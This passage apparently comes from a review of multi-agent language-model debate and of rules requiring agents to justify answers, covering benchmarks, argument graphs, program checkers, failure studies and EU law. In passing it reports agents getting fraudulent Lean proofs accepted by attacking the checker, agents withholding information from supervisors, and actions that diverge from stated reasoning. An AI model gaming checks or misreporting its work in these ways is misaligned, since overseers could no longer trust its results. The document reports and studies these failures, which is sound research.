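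Someone who only has to accept or reject an answer can check the stated reason without knowing where it came from. A bad justification can be a useful warning even if it isn't the real reason for the answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) describes a physics question on which Llama-3.1-8B's internal state favored the correct option, 1.58 m/s, at every step, while its written calculation came to 0.5 m/s. A checker could see from the calculation alone that it didn't support 1.58 m/s. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), a checker could have questioned 434 of the 697 wrong answers to counting problems because they couldn't be derived from the reasoning the models displayed.

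This kind of checking can also reject right answers. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) analyzed reasoning from two strong models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.5, on long logic problems. In 91 cases, a model correctly concluded that a statement couldn't be proved, but only 11% of the explanations identified the missing fact. An arbiter that required the right explanation would have rejected most of these correct answers.

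For some problems, a designer can make the stated reason the real one. Young describes a 2023 method by Lyu and colleagues in which a model translates a question into code and a program runs the code to get the answer. Such machine-checkable formats don't suit most questions of policy or judgment. On those questions, an agent that deferred to someone can still give a one-sided argument made up entirely of true statements, so checking each statement wouldn't reveal the deference.

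A checkable reason is useful whatever its origin, and a correct proof is just as good if an agent copied it. But origin matters when counting how many agents independently support an answer. If agent B adopts agent A's answer and then writes its own argument for it, a reader may count two independent judgments when there is only one. Saving each agent's first vote, as Nguyen and colleagues recommend, would show whether B reached the answer independently, even if B doesn't admit to deferring.

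## Comparisons of rules for what a justification must contain

In most experiments, agents could justify an answer with any text they liked. Some designers set stricter rules that require agents to state how confident they are, comment on a particular peer's reasoning, label each message as a proposal or a challenge, or supply something a program can check. These rules usually add model calls and text to read, so a gain over ordinary debate may come from the extra computation.

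### Confidence scores and filtered messages

In ReConcile, a 2024 method by Justin Chen, Swarnadeep Saha and Mohit Bansal, agents running on different models gave a confidence level with each answer and explanation. They read one another's responses, and the final vote gave more weight to confident agents. An advantage over ordinary debate wouldn't show that stating confidence helped, because the mix of models or the weighted vote could also have caused it.

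*Hear Both Sides* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026; not the team that studied medical consultations) tested confidence scores separately by adding them to debates among four copies of a small model. The program calculated each score from the probabilities the model had assigned to its own words, so the agents didn't have to say how sure they were.

The researchers also tested two filters. One passed on only the more confident half of the messages. The other used an extra call to the model to pick the responses that disagreed most with one another and with the majority. This second version also showed agents the confidence scores and the previous round's majority answer. Here is the accuracy of each method, averaged over six benchmarks and four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters:

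| Procedure | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 62.1% |
| Debate with confidence scores | 62.2% |
| Debate that keeps the more confident half | 60.7% |
| Majority vote on the four opening answers | 63.3% |
| Debate that keeps disagreeing messages | 66.3% |

Confidence scores made almost no difference on average, and discarding the less confident messages made debate slightly worse. This fits the theoretical result described earlier that confidence scores help only if they track correctness.

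The disagreement filter beat the vote by three points, but the debaters wrote at least twice as many answers as the voters, and the researchers reported the better-scoring of two debate rounds. Scores also vary between runs. The smallest model's average for a vote on opening answers was 49.9% in one set of runs and 52.4% in another, even though that vote can't be affected by which agents read which answers afterward.

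Preserving disagreement, the filter's purpose, also explains less than half of its improvement over ordinary debate. With Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary debate scored 46.3% on arithmetic and the disagreement filter scored 79.7%, but a filter that kept *similar* answers scored 73.0%, the same as the opening vote.

Forwarding messages unchanged seemed to help. The filter only names the messages to keep, and the program passes on the originals. When the filter had to copy out the messages, the smallest model's arithmetic accuracy fell from 74.7% to 57.0%, which the researchers attribute to inconsistent formatting.

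### Advice addressed to one peer

In ordinary debate, every agent reads all the responses, but no agent has to check any particular one. *Beyond Answer Sharing* (Bao, Du and colleagues, 2026) proposes TrueMAD, which makes every agent comment on every other agent's latest response before any agent revises its own. The comment may point out an error, support the reasoning, refine it or ask a question. Each agent then reads the comments addressed to it, along with all the responses, and decides whether to change its answer.

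The rule gives mistaken agents as many chances to persuade others as correct ones. In the calculation 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, agent C could tell agent A that it must calculate 24 × 12 before subtracting, but A would also write to C and might mistakenly advise it to cancel the two 24s.

TrueMAD also requires many more calls to the model. Four agents that debate for five rounds make 20 calls, and TrueMAD adds 12 comments before each of the four revisions, for a total of 68. Bao and colleagues therefore included two controls that also make 68 calls. The extra calls produced general notes on all the responses in one control and critiques of each agent's own response in the other. The table shows the average accuracy of individual agents running on Qwen3-30B-A3B, a 2025 model. AIME is a high-school mathematics competition.

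| Procedure | Calls per question | AIME | GPQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | 20 | 29.8% | 54.1% | 77.9% |
| Debate with an instruction to evaluate peers | 20 | 30.4% | 55.3% | 78.0% |
| Debate with general notes | 68 | 31.5% | 56.4% | 77.1% |
| Debate with self-critiques | 68 | 33.3% | 54.6% | 75.2% |
| TrueMAD | 68 | 35.4% | 58.0% | 79.3% |

On average, TrueMAD beat ordinary debate by 3.6 points and debate with general notes by 2.6. By that comparison, a little under a third of the gain comes from the extra calls and the rest from addressing comments to a particular agent. This split is rough because each procedure generated its own opening answers and the researchers ran each only three times. On GPQA, the 1.6-point difference between TrueMAD and debate with general notes could easily be chance. Telling agents to evaluate their peers added only 0.6 points, so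 having them write separate comments seems to matter more than telling them to engage with one another.

TrueMAD helped most when the majority started out wrong. On GPQA questions where at most one of the four agents was right at first, 17.2% of the final answers were right, compared with 9.8% in ordinary debate. Where at least three agents started out right, the two methods did almost equally well, at 93.2% and 93.7%. On AIME, when exactly one agent was right, at least two were right in the next round 55% of the time, compared with 25% in ordinary debate. Hao and colleagues found that ordinary justifications did little to help groups recover from a wrong majority.

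With TrueMAD, the group's final vote improved by 3.5 points on average, along with the individual answers. However, Bao and colleagues didn't compare TrueMAD with a vote among 68 independent answers. Their controls show that it is probably a better way to use calls within a debate, but those calls might be more useful for generating extra votes.

### Labeled moves and a minority report

Another approach is to regulate the whole discussion. In *From Debate to Deliberation*, Prakash (2026) assigns different roles, such as challenging proposals or combining them, to four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 Google model. Each message must carry one of 14 labels, including "propose," "challenge," "ground" (give evidence) and "update" (change one's position). The program rejects messages that don't follow the format.

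The agents first submit ideas privately, then challenge and revise them, and finally score the remaining options. If no option wins clearly, a fixed procedure picks one. The output includes the decision, unresolved objections, a minority report with the dissenters' reasons, and conditions for reopening the question.

Prakash tested the method on 45 open-ended tasks, such as designing software or analyzing a policy. A newer AI model graded the results from 1 to 10.

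| Method | All tasks | Five routine tasks | Five hidden-profile tasks | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 8.84 | 7.88 | 9.25 | 3,809 |
| Best of four answers, chosen by an AI judge | 8.78 | 8.86 | 9.30 | 31,987 |
| Unstructured debate | 7.75 | 8.58 | 9.03 | 9,458 |
| Labeled moves | 8.24 | 5.39 | 9.56 | 237,565 |

A single agent did better overall than the structured method, using about one sixtieth of the tokens. The structured method beat unstructured debate by 0.95 points on the 40 non-routine tasks but used about 25 times as many tokens. Over 60% of the 0.95-point lead comes from the ten software design tasks, on which unstructured debate did unusually badly. On the other 30 tasks, the lead averages about half a point.

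The labels don't appear to help. The method scored 8.24 with them and 8.32 without them. The second average covers only 25 tasks, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. Removing the roles or the decision procedure didn't lower the score either. The method did best on hidden-profile tasks, where structure may help because it makes agents disclose facts.

The minority report could still be useful as a record of disagreement that the final answer leaves out. But 98% of the structured sessions produced one, so users can't identify doubtful decisions just by checking whether there is a report. They would have to judge the objections in it, and Prakash didn't test whether those objections predict errors. Although the structured method's procedure was longer, its answers listed fewer risks and objections on average (4.3 and 3.8) than the single agent's (10.5 and 7.3).

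Strict formats can also reward the wrong things. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains*, Giovannelli and Kent (2026) have each agent fill in a form with its assumptions, evidence, claims and uncertainties. Most entries have a strength from 0 to 1, and no claim may be stronger than the weakest entry it depends on. The strength of the agent's overall position is the average strength of its claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims, so adding another claim of average strength raises it. The program also advises agents on how to raise this overall strength.

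Under this formula, a position with one claim of strength 1 scores 1 × 1/2 = 0.5, while a position with four claims of strength 0.7 scores 0.7 × 4/5 = 0.56. An agent with one conclusive argument could therefore raise its score by adding weaker ones. Other agents cross-examine the claims, which may expose some of this padding. Giovannelli and Kent designed the system for contested questions, where accuracy is hard to measure.

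### Arguments as a graph

A program can also work out which arguments survive the objections to them. In 1995, the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a framework that represents a dispute as a graph, with points for arguments and arrows for attacks. As *AMELIA* (2025) explains, Dung defined several rules for which arguments to accept together. The most cautious is grounded semantics, which works like this for three arguments about an invoice:

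| Argument | Attacks |
|---|---|
| A: We should pay, because the goods have arrived. | – |
| B: The goods haven't arrived, because the warehouse log doesn't list them. | A |
| C: The log is incomplete, because the system was down that day. | B |

*Rashomon Memory* (2026), which applies the rule to agents' memories, describes the calculation step by step. First, the program accepts every argument that nothing attacks, which here is C. It then accepts any argument if each of its attackers is attacked by an accepted argument. This adds A, because C attacks A's only attacker. Repeating this step adds nothing, so the program accepts A and C and rejects B.

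Ten more agents could repeat B without changing the result, as long as C also attacks their arguments. A lone agent can therefore defeat a majority, which it can't do in a vote. But if agent C invented the system failure, the company would still pay, because the program doesn't check whether anything is true.

Agents can also block a decision by objecting to everything. If B's supporter replies that the warehouse kept its log on paper that day, B also attacks C. Every argument then has an attacker, and the program accepts none. *Rashomon Memory* tells its agents to attack only when they have a genuine reason. Its three agents made between zero and six attacks on each of four test questions. With three arguments, six attacks means that each argument attacks both of the others, so none can be accepted.

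Other versions of the framework include supporting arguments and give each argument a strength. *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) uses a formula called DF-QuAD. For example, if a claim starts at 0.5 and has supporting arguments of strength 0.6 and 0.5, their combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If the only attacking argument has strength 0.4, support exceeds attack by 0.4, so the claim moves 40% of the way from 0.5 to 1, to 0.7. The program classifies a claim as true if its final strength is at least 0.5.

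This formula can count shared errors twice. If two agents make the same argument of strength 0.6, their combined support is 0.84. Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings, but this lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average.

In one set of experiments, three small models wrote arguments about claims from three datasets, and GPT-4o-mini rated the arguments. When every claim had a starting score of 0.5, this method averaged 66.3% accuracy, compared with 64.5% for a majority vote of the three models. When GPT-4o-mini's own rating of each claim replaced the 0.5, accuracy rose to 78.3%. But GPT-4o-mini scored 78.5% when it answered the questions directly, so most of the improvement came from consulting a better model, and the arguments added nothing to that model's own answers on average. A version that included arguments about the arguments scored 79.1%, but it needed over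 three times as many tokens from GPT-4o-mini.

The graph method still has an advantage over a debate in which one model argues for the correct answer and the other against it. On one dataset, such debates between Llama and Phi were 59.4% to 84.2% accurate, depending on the models' roles and which spoke first. The graph method scored about 82% with the same two models. Designers who don't know the correct answer can't make sure the better debater defends it, so they can't count on the debate's higher scores.

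Han, Xiong and Ma (2026) better tested the calculation itself in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, because they also gave the same arguments to an AI judge. They used DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 2,186 questions about how debates and discussions ended, such as whether a reply changed a forum poster's mind or which side won a Supreme Court case.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
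| ArgLLM, an earlier graph method (deeper version) | 64.6% |
| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.4% |
| Majority vote among five DeepSeek answers | 76.4% |
| A second model, Perplexity Decider, answers directly | 77.0% |
| New graph method, starting at 0.5 | 74.8% |
| New graph method, starting from Decider's estimate | 78.4% |
| DeepSeek judges the same arguments, graph and estimate | 75.1% |

The formula scored 3.3 points higher than the AI judge when both used the same arguments and starting estimate. Extra computation can't explain the difference, since the formula needs almost none. This is good evidence that a fixed rule can combine arguments better than a model that reads them. But the whole method added only 1.4 points to Decider's direct answers, and when Decider was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. The questions are also mostly about who persuaded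 an audience or a court, so success on them doesn't show that the method finds the truth.

Han and colleagues also used Dung's rule for fact-checking, with the more credible of two conflicting passages attacking the other. In one example, a headline said that a hot pepper had burned a hole in a man's esophagus, but the article below it attributed the injury to vomiting. The article had a higher credibility score, so it defeated the headline. Such conflicts were uncommon. With ten passages per question, the rule accepted every passage on 73–94% of questions, depending on the dataset, and in those cases it did not help the final model choose among them.

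Several recent systems vary this approach. *LLM-based Argument Mining meets Argumentation and Description Logics* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) extracts the graph from the text of an existing debate, so the debaters don't need to follow a special format. *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation* (2026) adds "uncertain" as a verdict, which would let a system refer doubtful claims to a person. *ART* (2026) replaces the fixed formula with an AI judge that compares each supporting argument with each attacking one. This is more flexible, but the result again depends on which arguments persuade a model. Even with a fixed formula, a model usually has to rate the arguments, so a misleading argument can still get a high score.

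### Justifications that a program can check

Persuasion matters much less if a program can check the justification. The program accepts a justification only if it passes a fixed test, regardless of how fluent the text is or how many agents agree with it.

| Justification | What the program does | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A calculation | Repeats the arithmetic | The agent may have chosen the wrong sum |
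| Software tests | Runs the code and compares its output with the expected output | The code may fail on inputs that the tests don't include |
| A quotation | Looks for the exact words in the source | The source may be false, or the context may change the meaning |
| A formal proof | Checks that every step follows from the rules | The formal statement may not match the original question |

For the sum 4 + 23 × 6 + 24 − 24 × 12, the program would reject A's and B's answer of 142 and accept C's answer of −122, so C wouldn't have to persuade anyone. In terms of the earlier formula for gains over voting, a perfect checker recovers every right answer that comes with a valid justification and never replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

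A checker also makes extra agents more useful. Suppose that each of nine agents independently has a 20% chance of solving a problem and supplying a valid proof. A majority will be right only 2% of the time, but at least one agent will succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.8⁹), and a perfect checker will recognize its proof. Part of the benefit therefore comes from the extra computation, because every attempt is another chance to find a solution. Copies of one model would gain less, since they tend to fail on the same problems.

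The benefit depends on how often the checker accepts wrong answers. Suppose agents write correct code 20% of the time, and the tests pass all correct code and 10% of incorrect code. Of every 100 attempts, 20 correct programs and 8 incorrect ones pass, so a program that passes is correct 71% of the time. Adding agents makes it more likely that at least one program passes, but not that a passing program is correct. Passing programs are less likely to be correct on harder problems. If only 2% of attempts were correct, 17% of the programs that passed the same tests would be correct.

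Agents may also attack the checker, as some did in the Lean experiment when they got fraudulent proofs accepted. The checker therefore has to run outside the agents' control, and the agents shouldn't be able to change the tests or the statement they have to prove. Someone also has to decide what to test, and an agent that writes both the code and its tests can make the same mistake in both.

For many questions, a program cannot fully check a justification. It can confirm that a contract contains a quoted clause, but not that the clause is unfair or that the agent quoted the most important one. It can verify a budget's arithmetic, but not that the budget reflects the right priorities. It can detect that agents omitted a relevant fact only if the designer has listed the facts they must report.

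Designers can still check part of a justification, as Chauvin and Jager did with their redrawing check for molecules. In a contract review, a program could check every quotation and calculation and mark the claims it verified. An arbiter could then focus on the rest, much as AgentAuditor directs its arbiter to the steps where agents' reasoning diverges. The marks would need to show exactly what the program verified, because a reader who sees ten verified quotations may too readily trust the conclusion an agent draws from them.

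## Evidence from working systems and existing requirements

In practice, agents often divide up a job and produce work that a program can't check against an answer key. Researchers can read the transcripts to see what went wrong, but this is much weaker evidence than a controlled test. A transcript shows only what happened under the rules the agents had, so researchers can't tell from it whether a different rule would have prevented the failure.

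### Failures in 1,642 transcripts

The best-known study of this kind comes from Berkeley. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, had experts read transcripts from agent systems that wrote software, solved mathematics problems and did similar work. The experts agreed on definitions of 14 kinds of failure, and an AI model then used the definitions to label 1,642 transcripts from seven systems. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Five of the 14 kinds matter most for a justification requirement:

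| Failure | Share of all failures |
|---|---|
| An agent's action doesn't match its stated reasoning | 13.2% |
| An agent checks the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| Nobody checks the work, or not fully | 8.2% |
| An agent ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| An agent withholds information | 0.85% |

Poor checking accounts for 17.3% of the failures, about 20 times as many as withheld information. One team writing a chess game checked that the code compiled but not that it followed the rules of chess. In a case of withheld information, an agent read that a login needed a phone number but didn't tell its supervisor, which had supplied an email address instead. The first row is a problem for anyone who relies on stated reasons, because a peer may approve an agent's reasoning and still be wrong about what the agent will do.

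The low figure for withheld information probably depends on the tasks. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied the same definitions to small models, partly on tasks that split the facts among agents, and found withheld information in 18.5% of conversations. The lower figure is a share of failures, not conversations, so the two aren't directly comparable. Cemri and colleagues' percentages have also changed between versions of their paper, as *Maat* (2026) notes, so older articles may quote different ones.

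The labels are uncertain. In *MAESTRO* (2026), several AI judges received the same outputs and definitions. They often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed on the type of failure.

A list of failures also needs to be compared with successful runs. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) makes this comparison for agents carrying out investigations. With Gemini 3 Flash, incorrect checking appeared in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. With GPT-OSS-120B, it appeared in 94% of failed runs and 50% of successful ones. Part of the gap may be due to the definition, because approving a wrong result counts as incorrect checking.

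Cemri and colleagues redesigned ChatDev, a simulated software company staffed by agents, so that work ended only when the reviewing agents approved it. Its success rate on one set of programming tasks rose from 25.0% to 40.6%. The set had only about 30 tasks, so the increase amounts to about five more working programs.

Single cases can show how a review goes wrong, but not how often. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents were forecasting the outcome of a prediction market and peer critique suppressed a correct minority view. VentureBeat's *AI teams agreed on the wrong answer in 75% of debates* (2026) makes a much bolder claim. The article was sponsored by Outshift, a unit of Cisco that makes software for coordinating agents. It does not report which models debated, on what questions or how many times, so the 75%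 figure is very weak evidence.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds a type of failure called "detection without consequence". An agent may notice a problem and describe it correctly, but requiring agents to justify their positions doesn't oblige anyone to fix it.

### Mutual review and a named safety lead

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, ran experiments on this problem with five Anthropic models from 2025 and 2026. In one task, agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less.

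No program could both stay within the budget and catch nearly all the sepsis cases. The test set had 100 patients, 28 of them with sepsis. A program that stays within the budget can treat at most 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. A program that catches 27 cases with no false alarms costs $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to decide how much safety to give up.

Each team had a manager and eight coders, who each wrote one part of the program. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than a single agent's. The gap was about 35 points with Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and 5 points or less with the other two models. Capability didn't predict the gap in general. When the agents built a news recommender that had to balance views against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points.

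Srinivasan and colleagues then required every coder to get a reviewer's approval before finishing. They tried three kinds of reviewer (a separate agent, another coder, and the manager), each with either general instructions or instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. The reviewer could reject the work and demand changes, which gave it more power than a critic has in most debates, but none of the six versions reliably closed the gap.

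Two other changes did better. One made a coder the safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. The other had the manager write a safety specification for the whole system before dividing up the work. The table shows the gain over an ordinary team in sepsis cases caught, averaged across the models. The last column shows how much of that gain remains after accounting for whether any agent tested the whole program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

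| Arrangement | Gain (percentage points) | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety specification | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

Having a lead seems to have helped mainly because someone then ran the finished program on patient data and repaired it. In an ordinary team, each coder could give good reasons for its own part while nobody looked at the finished program. The specification hardly changed how often agents tested, so it probably just made them more cautious. Neither the specification nor the lead helped consistently on its own. Only using both together reliably brought teams back to the level of a single agent, though with Opus 4.6 the recovery on the recommender was only partial.

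These are controlled comparisons, with about 30 runs for most combinations of model and arrangement, so they deserve far more weight than the transcript studies. The explanation for the effect is less certain than the effect itself, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 knew each run's outcome when it judged who had tested and fixed what, and because the same behaviors explained much less of the gap on the recommender. The safety score also rewards caution, since a program that treats everybody would get a perfect score. The study therefore measures whether a team makes the same trade-off as a single agent, not whether it reaches the best decision.

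Opus 4.1 gave similar results on ten consulting tasks, some of them ethically dubious. Proposals made with an independent ethics lead scored higher on ethics than a single agent's, and adding a safety document raised the scores further. That test did not include the reviewing arrangements.

### Panels that review research papers

Peer review is a natural test of a justification requirement, because reviewers must give reasons for their scores and can read each other's reasons. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared up to eight models from different families with the human reviewers of 1,404 submissions to six machine learning conferences held between 2021 and 2025. The comparison covered each stage of review, from the first reviews to the final decision.

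Individual models' scores agreed with a human reviewer's about as closely as another human's did. But eight models together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 human reviewers, because the models' errors were two to four times as correlated as the humans'. Their pooled reviews still missed 33–47% of the weaknesses that people had raised.

According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026), when the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including using more varied models, pointing out weaknesses the panel had missed and discouraging conformity. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores. Since telling the panel what it had missed wasn't enough, asking its members for more reasons seems unlikely to be enough either.

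The researchers also had nine AI models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of submissions when they read AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human ones. This comparison favors the human reviews because the people who made the real decisions had read them, and some of those decisions were surely mistakes. The AI reviews therefore led to different verdicts, but not necessarily worse ones.

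King and Worthington (2026) reach a much more favorable conclusion in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They found AI reviews better than those of well-paid human experts on every measure they could construct. Both findings can be true, since one AI review may be excellent and a second may still add little because it praises and overlooks the same things. In the largest deployment so far, the AAAI-26 conference added just one AI review to the human reviews of each of 22,977 papers.

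Human reviewers' scores converge too. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites a study of reviews to which the papers' authors had replied. Reviewers who had scored a paper below its average later raised their score 62.8% of the time, compared with 20.2% for those who had scored it above the average. The low scorers may have found the replies convincing, but they also had more room to move up. The experiment with AI panels is similarly ambiguous. It had no condition in which the models saw only one another's scores, so it is unclear whether the written reasons or the scores made the models converge.

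### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires records and explanations of decisions, but only for some systems. Article 12 says that high-risk AI systems must allow the "automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organization using it to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

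These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety laws.

Suppose a bank has three agents assess a loan application. A log of the inputs, votes and times would record events, and Article 12 doesn't mention the agents' reasons. Under Article 86, if the bank relies on such a system to refuse the loan, the applicant can ask it for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the system counts as high-risk, so it probably has little practical effect until the postponed rules apply.

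An older law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a company makes a significant decision about them entirely by automated means. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman whom a phone company had refused a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is a good enough explanation, because a person has to be able to understand it. A bank that gave an applicant the full transcript of its agents' debate might therefore not meet this requirement. A short summary would be easier to understand, but it would mislead the applicant if the agents' stated reasons weren't faithful.

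All of these are duties that companies owe to people. None requires an agent to read another agent's reasons, let alone persuade it, so a company could comply using agents that only vote, or fail to comply using agents that debate at length but keep no log. The AI Act comes closest to a rule for group decisions in Article 14. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, at least two people must generally confirm a match *separately* before anyone acts on it.

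### Reasons in messages between agents

Technical standards don't require reasons either. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a standard for messages between agents from different companies. In its 2025 specification, a message has identifiers, the sender's role, content (text, files or data) and optional metadata. An agent can write its reasons in the text, but the message has no separate field for them, so a receiving program can't easily reject a message that lacks them.

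The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, mainly connects agents to tools and data. Its 2025 versions have a "reason" field, but it is optional and is for explaining why a program canceled a request.

A company could add the missing rule itself by defining a justification field as an A2A extension and making it compulsory, since A2A lets an agent refuse to work with others that don't support an extension. According to VentureBeat, Outshift has published two protocols that work above A2A and MCP, one for agreeing on a goal before work starts and one for negotiating during it. A common format may not fix much, though. Cemri and colleagues point out that agents misunderstood each other even within a single system, where they could already write freely in ordinary language.

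In 2002, the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents published a standard library of message types for software agents. The standard required agents to give a reason when they refused a request, rejected a proposal, or tried to do something and failed, but not when they asserted a fact or accepted a proposal.
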